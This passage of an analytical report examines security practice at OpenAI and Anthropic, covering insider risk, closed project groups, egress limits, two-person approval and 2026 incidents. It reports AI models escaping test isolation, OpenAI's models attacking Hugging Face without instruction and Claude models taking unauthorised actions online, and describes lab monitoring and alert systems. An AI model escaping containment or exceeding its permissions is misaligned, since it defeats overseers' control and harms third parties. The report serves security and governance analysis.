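| Staff often changed internal test tools, and the company did not regularly review the tools for security | It now reviews its internal tools regularly |

Most of these replies describe OpenAI's current practice, so they do not contradict what the employees said about the past. But hindsight may have influenced the employees' accounts, because Reuters published them soon after the arrest of an engineer accused of planting a recording device at the company.

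OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo. *Reflections on OpenAI* (calv.info), by an engineer who worked there from May 2024 until mid-2025, describes a "giant monorepo", though he did not present it as a security problem. A shared repository makes it easy to build on a colleague's code, and he described small groups starting projects without asking permission.

A thief who copied the monorepo could not run OpenAI's models, because the weights are not in it, but could learn valuable techniques from the code. OpenAI says it keeps "much" of its most sensitive work elsewhere, so the employees could still be right about the rest.

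The monorepo was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now search that much material. In July 2026 three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. They also gained access to internal systems, including the monorepo, and told OpenAI what they had found. Wide access is therefore a risk even when every employee is loyal.

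The test tools included sandboxes, closed environments in which researchers try out new models. Researchers altered the sandboxes to suit their work, and some changes went into use without a security test. Office workers in the shadow security study also adapted their tools when the official ones did not fit. But a flaw in a shared sandbox affects everyone who uses it. A company could keep delays short by reviewing only changes that affect a sandbox's boundary and leaving researchers free to alter the rest.

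### The 2023 intrusion

Early in 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, says the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its AI.

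OpenAI executives told the staff about the hack at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) quotes OpenAI as saying it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue".

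OpenAI later told Reuters that the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. This makes the intrusion sound less serious, but it also supports the employees' complaint. If the intruder took details of GPT-4 from those channels, as Reuters reports, anyone at OpenAI could have read them.

OpenAI told its staff about a real attack, as many security specialists recommend. Some employees began to worry that China could steal the company's technology too, and asked how seriously OpenAI took security. A briefing like this can win support for new rules, but staff may lose trust in the company if they see little change afterwards.

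Executives had an argument for modest security in 2024. That year Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told The New York Times that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm to society. By Herley's test, a small expected harm justifies only a small burden on staff. The argument is weaker for techniques than for weights, because a stolen technique may later help someone build a much more dangerous model.

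### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo in 2023 titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He argued that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He shared the memo with some board members later that year, after the intrusion. OpenAI says it had dealt with the intrusion and told the board about it before he joined.

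OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. Woo and Palazzolo of The Information reported that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It was unclear what they were accused of leaking.

Aschenbrenner gave his account on a podcast that June. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports him as saying that human resources gave him a formal warning after he took his concerns to the board. NDTV quoted him at the time as saying that leaders were "very unhappy" that he had done so, apparently because the board then pressed them about security. He said that when OpenAI fired him, it told him explicitly that the memo was "a major reason". Before the dismissal, a lawyer had questioned him about his views on AI progress and security, and he said he was also asked about his team's loyalty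 to the company.

He acknowledged that OpenAI had also accused him of sharing a document containing sensitive information, but denied that it was sensitive. He said that employees commonly showed such documents to outside researchers for feedback, and that he had taken precautions against a leak.

An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, but that they "did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security.

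In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi sided with Aschenbrenner. He reported that OpenAI had also complained that Aschenbrenner told a think tank and a friend that the government would probably take over the most advanced AI projects. Aschenbrenner replied that such conversations were normal at the company. The blogger had seen no denials when he wrote, but OpenAI has since denied that the memo led to the dismissal.

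Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter, and both accounts could be partly true. Leaders who were angry about the memo may have looked harder for a leak and then found one. Company politics may also have played a part, as Aschenbrenner claimed. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who in 2023 had joined a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman.

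Whatever the reason, his colleagues saw OpenAI dismiss someone for a breach of secrecy after he had complained about security. If many people at a company share documents with outsiders and only a critic loses his job for it, the rule will look like a pretext, even if he did break it. To prevent this, a company can write down what staff may share and with whom, and apply the rule to everyone. It can also promise not to punish anyone for taking a security concern to the board. A similar dispute arose in October 2026. The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»* reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of confidential information.

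### Closed project groups

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had overhauled its security. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, which reproduces the start of the report, says the company had been tightening its rules since 2024. OpenAI sped up the changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025.

OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anyone who can use ChatGPT can collect its answers, so keeping employees out of one another's projects would not have prevented this. DeepSeek's success seems to have convinced OpenAI's leaders that their technology was worth stealing, by distillation or other means.

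SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) describes the main security changes at OpenAI. Under a system called tenting, only employees whom the company had "read into" a project could see its code and data or take part in its discussions. OpenAI had used this system for o1, a model it developed in 2024. It also required fingerprint scans for sensitive areas, cut some systems off from outside networks, and let others connect to the internet only with approval. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* adds that the company limited where employees could discuss sensitive work.

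OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was investing heavily in security and privacy. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the company denied it was responding to any specific breach.

The closed groups made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing", one person told the Financial Times. The same person said OpenAI later gave more people access to the parts they needed without showing them the rest. The quotation above is the only one from staff about the effects, and no one has published a measure of the delay.

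Suppose a project has ten secrets, and 30 people outside it each need to know one. If the company admits them all to the project, each person learns nine secrets they don't need. If it refuses, they cannot finish their work. Granting access to each secret separately solves both problems, but someone has to decide who needs which secret and keep the permissions up to date.

Closed groups also conflict with how OpenAI moves staff between teams. *Reflections on OpenAI*, an engineer's account of working there, describes how his team built Codex, a coding product, in seven weeks. When the team asked for help to meet the launch date, two engineers from ChatGPT joined the next day. If they had needed a week to get clearance, they would have missed a seventh of the project. To keep this speed, a company has to be able to approve people joining a closed project within hours.

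OpenAI seems to have closed off its main projects and finances while leaving much of its everyday engineering open to employees. The engineer found the company "very secretive" in 2025 and could not tell people in detail what he was working on. OpenAI divided Slack into several workspaces with different permissions and guarded its revenue figures especially closely, but it still used the monorepo.

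He also describes a harmless workaround. When OpenAI released company merchandise, so many people tried to order it that the online shop crashed, and staff shared an internal post explaining how to get past the problem. Engineers would probably share a way past a badly designed security rule just as quickly.

### Cuts to the insider-risk team

A month before the Financial Times report, The Information reported that OpenAI had laid off some of its insider-risk team, which was responsible for stopping staff from leaking weights and other secrets. OpenAI confirmed the cuts and said it had to adapt to a wider range of threats as it grew, according to Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*.

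The cuts therefore happened, but it is unclear how many people left or whether OpenAI replaced them. The cuts could have been part of a reorganisation rather than a retreat. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) still lists insider-risk programmes among the company's defences, along with access controls, limits on outgoing data and monitoring.

Employees may still have found it odd that OpenAI dismissed some of the people who watched for insider threats at the same time as it asked staff to scan their fingerprints and stay out of one another's projects. A company that makes such cuts should tell its staff who will take over the work, or they may think the new restrictions are only for show.

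### Speed and security

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, later wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. He also thought they cared more about moving fast than about protecting themselves, even against America's greatest adversaries.

Internal messages support his view of what leaders want. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report from 2026, describes emails in which two employees warned top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no protection. Months later, its AI agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

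The reporters saw messages from the time, which makes this stronger evidence than an employee's memory of a meeting. The warning was mainly about tests rather than theft, but executives made the same choice between safety and a release date. OpenAI replied that it takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, though it recognised "a need to move faster".

Aschenbrenner explained in 2024 why competition might force leaders into such choices. In the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he called security a "tragedy of the commons", in which each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. If two companies each need ten months to finish a model and good security slows research by 10 percent, a company that adopts it alone will take just over 11 months and finish almost five weeks after its rival. If both adopt it, neither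 gains on the other.

He thought the United States should accept the slowdown, since 90 percent of the normal pace is better than losing the whole lead to thieves. But this assumes theft is certain without the security measures and impossible with them. If the measures instead reduced the chance of theft to 20 percent, and a stolen lead were worth nothing, the country would keep, on average, 72 percent of its advantage (0.9 × 0.8). The slowdown would then be worthwhile only if the chance of theft without the measures were above 28 percent.

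Aschenbrenner also cites a security expert who thought China could probably steal the weights even after a private crash security programme, if it made the theft its top priority. If the expert is right, security measures would achieve much less for the same delay. They could still keep out criminals and less determined states, so companies have good reason to start with measures that take little of their researchers' time.

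DePue's "can't" is too strong. OpenAI had already accepted slower work in its closed projects in 2025. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI suspended some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security in August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources, and later held back a new model.

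Aschenbrenner also gives quantitative trading firms as a counterexample. These firms use mathematical models to buy and sell, and they compete fiercely. People in the business told him that an employee could reveal enough in an hour's conversation to wipe out a firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. Their staff probably see more clearly than most AI researchers how a leak would reduce profits.

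OpenAI slowed down mostly after shocks. It tightened its rules faster after DeepSeek's success, and paused training after an attack that outsiders knew about. Warnings from its own employees seem to have had much less effect. A more accurate version of DePue's claim would be that leaders rarely slow down for a threat that has not yet embarrassed them or helped a competitor.

Other companies also started with little security. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an early member of Anthropic's security team recalls that the team had two part-time members in 2022. Anthropic was much smaller then, but a company that adds security late has to change habits its researchers have already formed. Aschenbrenner therefore expected gradual tightening to harm research less than a sudden crackdown.

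Rules that apply to every company would ease the pressure on each one. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026) argues for organisational governance standards to end the industry's "move fast and break things" attitude. It says that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that companies also need to change how they are organised so that staff use them. Someone would have to check compliance, because in the example above a company that secretly ignored the standards would still gain almost five weeks.

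### Open science and the market for researchers

Machine learning grew out of universities, where scientists discuss their methods openly. According to Reuters, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to keep some of this openness to attract staff and encourage new ideas. A researcher who joined for that openness may feel that closed projects break a promise.

Physicists faced the same conflict when they realised an atomic bomb was possible. Leo Szilard wanted to keep the research secret from Nazi Germany, but Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. Aschenbrenner recounts that most physicists rejected Szilard's view at first and accepted secrecy only as the military danger became clear. He hoped AI researchers would also change their minds in time.

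Researchers at the leading AI companies have already accepted one kind of secrecy, since the companies had largely stopped publishing their advances by 2024. Researchers who cannot publish lose some recognition but can still use everything the company knows. Secrecy between colleagues is harder to accept because a researcher who is shut out of a project may miss an idea needed for the next experiment.

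Competition for staff makes strict security rules riskier for a company, because researchers with good offers elsewhere can leave if a rule makes their job miserable. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million or more.

OpenAI also cannot make up for weak internal controls by hiring only Americans. Federal and California law prevent it from rejecting applicants because of their nationality, and Matt Knight, its head of security in 2024, said the company needed the "best and brightest minds" despite the risks. It therefore has to limit access according to the work people do. Such limits are also easier to justify to staff, because they apply to everyone and do not treat foreign colleagues as suspects.

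Not all researchers want more openness. OpenAI's own employees warned its leaders before ChatGPT, and some staff have become more worried about open access as the models have improved. When a company introduces closed projects, employees with such concerns could help it decide which secrets need protection and try out the rules before everyone else has to follow them.

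## Anthropic: limits on outgoing data and two-person approval

While OpenAI was restricting access to its projects in 2025, Anthropic tightened the controls around its model weights. It announced more than 100 new security controls that May, when it launched its Claude Opus 4 model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main ones.

AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a set of safeguards in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy at the time committed Anthropic not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, the company must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covers attacks by criminal groups and corporate spies, but not by states that specifically target Anthropic. The main worry was that a model might help people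 with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could not rule it out.

### Approvals, approved software and code review

An employee who needs the weights has to confirm their identity with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically, so the security team has fewer open permissions to watch.

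Much of the burden depends on how long a permission lasts. Suppose 50 researchers use the weights every working day, and each request takes five minutes of the researcher's time and five of the approver's. Daily permissions would take about eight hours of work a day across the company. Weekly permissions would cut that to less than two hours a day, but an approved account would stay open for days. Anthropic has not published its time limit or how long people wait for approval.

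Anthropic also lets only approved programs run on company devices. This blocks the simpler kinds of malicious software, but researchers have to wait for approval to use a new tool. Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) still lists plans from October 2024, which include giving employees computer accessories from trusted sources. These would be a safe alternative to products like the rigged charging cable that Nevo described.

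Some changes to the most sensitive code now need additional reviews, and named teams are responsible for the critical parts. To "maintain productivity", Anthropic uses its model Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Claude also speeds up the repeat review needed when a programmer slightly changes code that was already approved. Anthropic wrote that the new rules did not significantly reduce engineering speed, but it gave no measurements.

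### How much time an egress limit buys

Anthropic considered most of these measures standard practice at security-conscious companies. It described its egress limit, which restricts how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold the weights, as more experimental.

As a made-up example, suppose the weights take up two terabytes and data can leave at no more than 10 megabytes a second. Copying all of the weights would take about 56 hours, but the limit would hardly delay most of what a researcher sends out in a day. The table also shows the effect of a limit ten times stricter.

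| Transfer | At 10 MB per second | At 1 MB per second |
|---|---|---|
| A graph (1 MB) | 0.1 seconds | 1 second |
| Results of an experiment (5 GB) | 8 minutes | 83 minutes |
| A large dataset (200 GB) | 5.6 hours | 56 hours |
| The full weights (2 TB) | 56 hours | 23 days |

The stricter limit gives the security team three weeks to notice a theft, but anyone with five gigabytes of results has to wait more than an hour. A company could shorten that wait by letting researchers analyse their results inside the protected network and send out only a summary.

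A speed limit on outgoing data protects the weights only if someone or something reacts to a suspicious transfer. At 10 megabytes a second, about 26 terabytes could leave in a 30-day month, enough for 13 copies of the weights. RAND's monthly quota of one gigabyte per researcher, by contrast, would delay a thief for decades even if no one were watching. Anthropic relies on systems that look for unusual bandwidth use and can block suspicious traffic.

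Suppose the alarm goes off once an account has sent 100 gigabytes in a day. A thief working at full speed would trigger it after 2.8 hours, with 5 percent of the weights. But if a compressed or partial copy were a tenth of the size, as RAND advises companies to assume, the thief would already have half of it, and the company would have less than three hours to stop the rest from leaving.

A thief who started at six on a Friday evening would finish a full copy at about half past one on Monday morning, so the company needs an automatic block or people on duty all weekend, and probably both. An automatic block will sometimes stop an honest researcher who is moving a 200-gigabyte dataset before a deadline. If no one can lift the block until Monday, that researcher will look for a way around it next time.

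Anthropic called its limit "preliminary" in 2025 and expected to lower it until a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before being detected. To set the limit, engineers first had to find out how data was leaving the company's internal systems. That knowledge helps the security team tell a theft from a normal transfer and can show which teams a tighter limit would hurt.

Ideas and short documents can still get past the limit. It also does not stop someone from carrying away a storage device or misusing the model inside the network. Copies stored where there is no such limit are also unprotected, so Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, such as restricted access and protection against their own insiders.

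### How Anthropic introduced the controls

After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to apply the stronger protections to its next, most advanced model, whether or not tests showed that they were necessary. It wanted time to find and fix problems before the protections were required.

In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic also gave some attention to the people who would use the controls. It said it would provide "robust, user-friendly tooling without direct access to model weights", which is close to RAND's idea of a restricted interface. It also planned to teach employees about insider risk and give them incentives to report it. However, the 2025 report does not cover what researchers thought of the new tools or whether more people reported risks.

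Some staff were still working outside the controls when the standard took effect. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, but did not publish how many there were. If it removes exceptions before it has built tools for the work that requires them, staff will probably replace some of them with hidden workarounds. Anthropic also planned to track how quickly it resolved exceptions, which would at least show whether they were accumulating.

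About 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles in May 2025, just within the 5 to 10 percent range anticipated in the standard.

In a 2023 post on protecting advanced models, Anthropic warned that when everything is going well, security can feel unnecessary or "in tension with other company goals". To keep staff informed, version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, committed Anthropic to share summaries of its safeguards reports with staff who have ordinary clearance, and nearly complete versions with a smaller group. Anthropic also promised to warn people inside the company that training might have to pause if the protections were not ready. An early warning lets researchers plan for a pause and gives them a practical reason to want the security work finished on time.

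### The change in insider coverage

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning the most capable employees working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders".

Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders by their access rather than their skill. The term covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access to them, so it includes everyone who can request such access through the two-person approval system. Anthropic still has controls that make theft harder for these employees, but its standard no longer requires it to show that these employees would fail to steal the weights.

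Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's list of changes. It thought a weapons disaster would require many people to have access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets around a model's safeguards, than through theft. It considered the employees capable of stealing a model too few to change the risk much. The standard also applies to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. For those, Anthropic was mainly worried that a model might sabotage the company from within, which does not require theft.

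Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected the day after the launch in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2024), a page of short posts he had begun the year before. He guessed that the definition might cover a large share of Anthropic's technical staff, and doubted that the company could then be well protected even against organised criminals, who often break into an employee's account and use its access. Two-person approval partly addresses this objection, but less so if colleagues approve requests without reading them.

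Greenblatt also disputed the claim that theft matters little for weapons. He argued that someone might steal a model because it is valuable, and that it could then spread to many others. He seems right that the number of potential thieves is a poor guide to the danger, since one stolen copy is enough. Anthropic's argument is stronger if jailbreaks are much easier than theft, because people who want to misuse a model would then have little need to steal it.

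He also argues that an employee who knows the systems can judge them by asking, "Could I steal the weights?" If the standard requires protection against such employees, a yes gives them a clear complaint that colleagues will understand. Once the standard drops that requirement, a yes no longer proves that the company has broken its rules, and staff may find it harder to tell whether security is good enough, or to persuade managers that it isn't.

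Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had changed the standard because its controls did not meet the old one, which might have put it in breach of its own policy for a time. He acknowledged other explanations, including that Anthropic had temporary measures that met the higher standard but were too costly to keep up. No public evidence shows which explanation is correct.

Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that a company may understand a risk better as a decision approaches, and may then reasonably conclude that a lower standard is enough. Greenblatt answered that outsiders need time to comment before a company weakens a policy. Cotton-Barratt was fairly sympathetic and suggested that companies set a public comment period, even a short one. A similar period for employees would be useful, since they know which protections work and which are too slow to use.

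The change could mean that Anthropic fitted its standard to what staff would tolerate. Stopping insiders who have approved access usually requires the measures researchers dislike most, such as isolated computers and much smaller groups with access to the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about these measures because they might harm productivity. Anthropic could plausibly have decided that the extra protection was not worth that harm.

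But Anthropic did not give this reason, and it has been open about workload before. In October 2024 it extended the interval between its safety evaluations from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It also kept two-person approval, which adds work for the same people it had removed from the standard. The burden on staff may have influenced the decision on insiders, but so might engineering difficulty or the launch date. The change is better evidence that a company can revise a voluntary standard at the last minute than of what Anthropic's researchers would have tolerated.

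### Security goals and reporting in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February. When introducing it, Anthropic wrote that implementing ASL-3 "did prove feasible". This is the company's own assessment of whether it could install the safeguards, and it doesn't measure how much they burdened researchers.

The new policy relies more on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security and other safety work. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation that studies AI governance, reports that Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious but achievable". One was to start "moonshot" projects aimed at unprecedented levels of security. By April, Anthropic (2026) had chosen two projects and begun work on them, so it marked the goal as complete. Because the goal was only to start the projects, completing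 it did not mean the weights were any safer yet.

Goals are easier to adjust than requirements, so if a planned control makes research miserable, Anthropic can change it without breaking a rule. But managers could also use that freedom to drop a useful control because a powerful team objects. Anthropic says it will try not to make goals less ambitious merely because it cannot carry them out, and it records the changes publicly. Explaining the burden that led to each change would help staff and outsiders even more.

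The public version of the roadmap leaves out details that might help an attacker. Anthropic (2026) gives the full version to all full-time employees, its board and an outside trust that oversees the company's mission. Staff can therefore see what the security team is trying to achieve and prepare for changes to their own work. But every additional reader might reveal the gaps in the company's defences, so this openness depends on a good security culture.

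Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company completed a goal on "world-class internal red-teaming" on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was about testing its safeguards against people who misuse its models, so meeting it could improve those safeguards without making the weights any harder to steal.

Employees who think the company is breaking the policy can report it anonymously. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to investigate their reports. Complaints about the officer in charge of the policy could go to the board. Anthropic also lists an emergency alert system and a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements.

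In February 2026 Anthropic updated its internal reporting rules. Anthropic says the update added more ways to report and let employees make informal inquiries about possible violations. An informal route could be particularly useful for security, because a researcher who notices a strange exception may not know whether it breaks a rule, and asking about it is easier than accusing a colleague.

AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing at AI companies, points out that the published reporting policy is not a complete whistleblowing policy. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, while Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not made public. Staff may also find a rule burdensome when nobody has broken it. In Version 2.2 of the scaling policy, Anthropic promised them a way to raise "implementation challenges", which could include a slow approval system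 or a missing tool. To hear about workarounds early, Anthropic would need to answer these complaints as reliably as it investigates violations.

### Misconfigured tests and borrowed engineers

In 2026 Anthropic had security failures that its limits on the weights did not cover. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The models were supposed to be in a closed environment run by an outside company, but someone had set it up wrongly, so they could reach the internet. Anthropic had removed the models' safeguards against hacking for the tests. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had permission to use the internet but took actions there that no one had authorised.

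These incidents show how much depends on routine checks, such as confirming that a test environment is closed before starting a test, and on someone reading the records afterwards, though none of them involved a theft of weights. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar, the first incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. An egress limit would fail in the same way if the company recorded suspicious transfers but no one checked the records for months.

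Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the company also planned better containment and monitoring, introduced new rules for outside testers and temporarily moved 150 product engineers to work focused mainly on security.

That is more people than the whole security team in RAND's benchmark for a company of 2,000. Product engineers know which tools their colleagues depend on and where a new rule would cause trouble. They could build the interfaces and faster approval systems that a small security team lacks the time to build. When they return to their old teams, they may also explain the rules better than a stranger from the security department could.

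The loan also has drawbacks. Product work slows while the engineers are away, and they may need training before they can design safe systems. If they all leave at once, the permanent team could inherit tools it doesn't know how to maintain. Anthropic would get more from the loan if each engineer finished a piece of work, handed it over and stayed in contact with the people who run it.

### The Cathedral intrusion

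In October 2026, Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, told Anthropic that it had broken into the company's internal systems. The Washington Post was the first to report this, on 26 October, according to 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*.

Anthropic runs a programme that pays outside researchers to find weaknesses. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers tried to break in for a few days without success, and that its AI agents then got in within 12 hours through flaws in business software made by other companies. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer information, and Slack messages. According to Inc. Russia, employees discussed Anthropic's advanced models in some of those messages.

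Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disputed its importance. It said Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Cathedral had not reached the weights, the source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

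Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, as is normal in the industry. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to the US government, so it benefits if the danger seems serious, whereas Anthropic benefits if it seems minor. Inc. Russia also reports that Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, studied the findings, called them serious and thought they revealed a gap in how Anthropic worked with outside software suppliers.

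If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its office systems and its weights held. But Slack messages about advanced models may contain the kind of know-how that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want companies to compartmentalize. A hostile actor trying to recruit insiders could also use the exposed salary data to choose whom to approach and how much to offer.

Even researchers who followed every rule about the weights could have had their messages exposed through software that another department used. Anthropic switched off the affected services until their suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws, so staff had to work without them. In April, outsiders had used Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, which had already shown that suppliers were a weak point. A company that asks its researchers to wait for a colleague's approval should be at least as strict about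 the software it connects to their messages.

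## OpenAI in 2026: paused research and security sprints

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of the AI company Hugging Face. No one had instructed them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI then stopped some of its research and moved a large number of engineers to security, which years of warnings from its own staff had not achieved.

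### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the first pause, in which the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed its workloads (training runs, tests and other computing jobs) one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first.

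On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI defines a critical model as one that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements. The pause was a precaution, since Astra had played no part in the July attack.

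OpenAI also suspended some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

| When | What OpenAI paused | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| July, right after the attack | Advanced models that could execute code or reach the internet | Job by job, as OpenAI cleared each one |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that fell short of the new requirements | Many jobs were still waiting on 18 August |
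| Before 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After two weeks |
| Before 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Unclear |

After its 2004 stand-down, Los Alamos restarted its low-risk work first. When OpenAI moved work to the new environments, it instead gave priority to safety and alignment research, which aims to make models behave as intended. This showed staff that the company was sincere about its reason for the pause. But the first users of a new system usually find its faults, so safety researchers may have lost time to problems that later teams didn't have.

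### What the response cost

OpenAI admitted that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either. Lost time should be easier to measure than it was at Los Alamos, because OpenAI's clusters can log when each job stops and restarts.

OpenAI did estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covers. In a cluster of 1,000 chips running only monitored work, about 833 chips would do research and the other 167 would run the monitors. If only 40 percent of the research needed monitoring, the monitors would take about 74 chips. OpenAI says the actual overhead varies widely between workloads.

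Researchers would notice this cost mainly as a longer wait for chips. They would have no form to fill in or colleague to chase for approval, so they would probably resent it less than an extra login step that costs the company far less. The company can also shorten the wait by buying more chips, but spending money won't make its researchers more patient.

Alerts are more disruptive. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a critical security boundary seems to be at risk, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even if everyone met these targets, a suspicious run could continue for about an hour.

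When the teams are in doubt, the run stops. This is safer, but someone who understands the experiment may have to answer a page at three in the morning or lose hours of training. How long researchers tolerate this will depend largely on the number of false alarms. If most alerts are harmless, tired people will start to clear them without looking properly, much as internet users learned to click through browser warnings.

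### Isolation and shorter-lived permissions

OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any job that runs untrusted code, including code written by a model, or software that a model's output could compromise. Researchers had often altered their sandboxes, so an experiment that worked in June might need rewriting before it could run again in September.

The company also designed its network controls so that an attacker, or a misbehaving model, cannot reach the internet or other internal networks by compromising a single job or supporting service. Researchers whose jobs downloaded software or data partway through would have to collect everything beforehand or use an approved route. This is a small change for a routine test but a bigger one for research on agents that search the web, because going online is part of the experiment.

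OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force even when not needed. Shared services had saved time by letting many teams use what one team maintained, and standing privileges had let researchers start work without asking. Without them, researchers need replacement services and a quick way to get temporary access. OpenAI described the restrictions in some detail but did not report how long access requests take, which would be a better measure of the daily burden.

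The July attack gave the company a better way to explain these limits. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Dalton, a speaker at the Black Hat security conference, said an agent's reach depends on the permissions it gains and the systems it can contact. An agent working through a researcher's account can reach whatever the account can, so a security team can limit the account without accusing the researcher.

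### The Hacktron break-in

Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI learned that the Hacktron researchers had broken into its own systems. They reached its shared code repository and then reported what they had found. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, a Wall Street Journal report, says they began on 23 July with a flaw in the outside software that runs OpenAI's public discussion forum. An older Anthropic model could not produce a working attack, but a new one that Anthropic released that evening had produced one by the next day.

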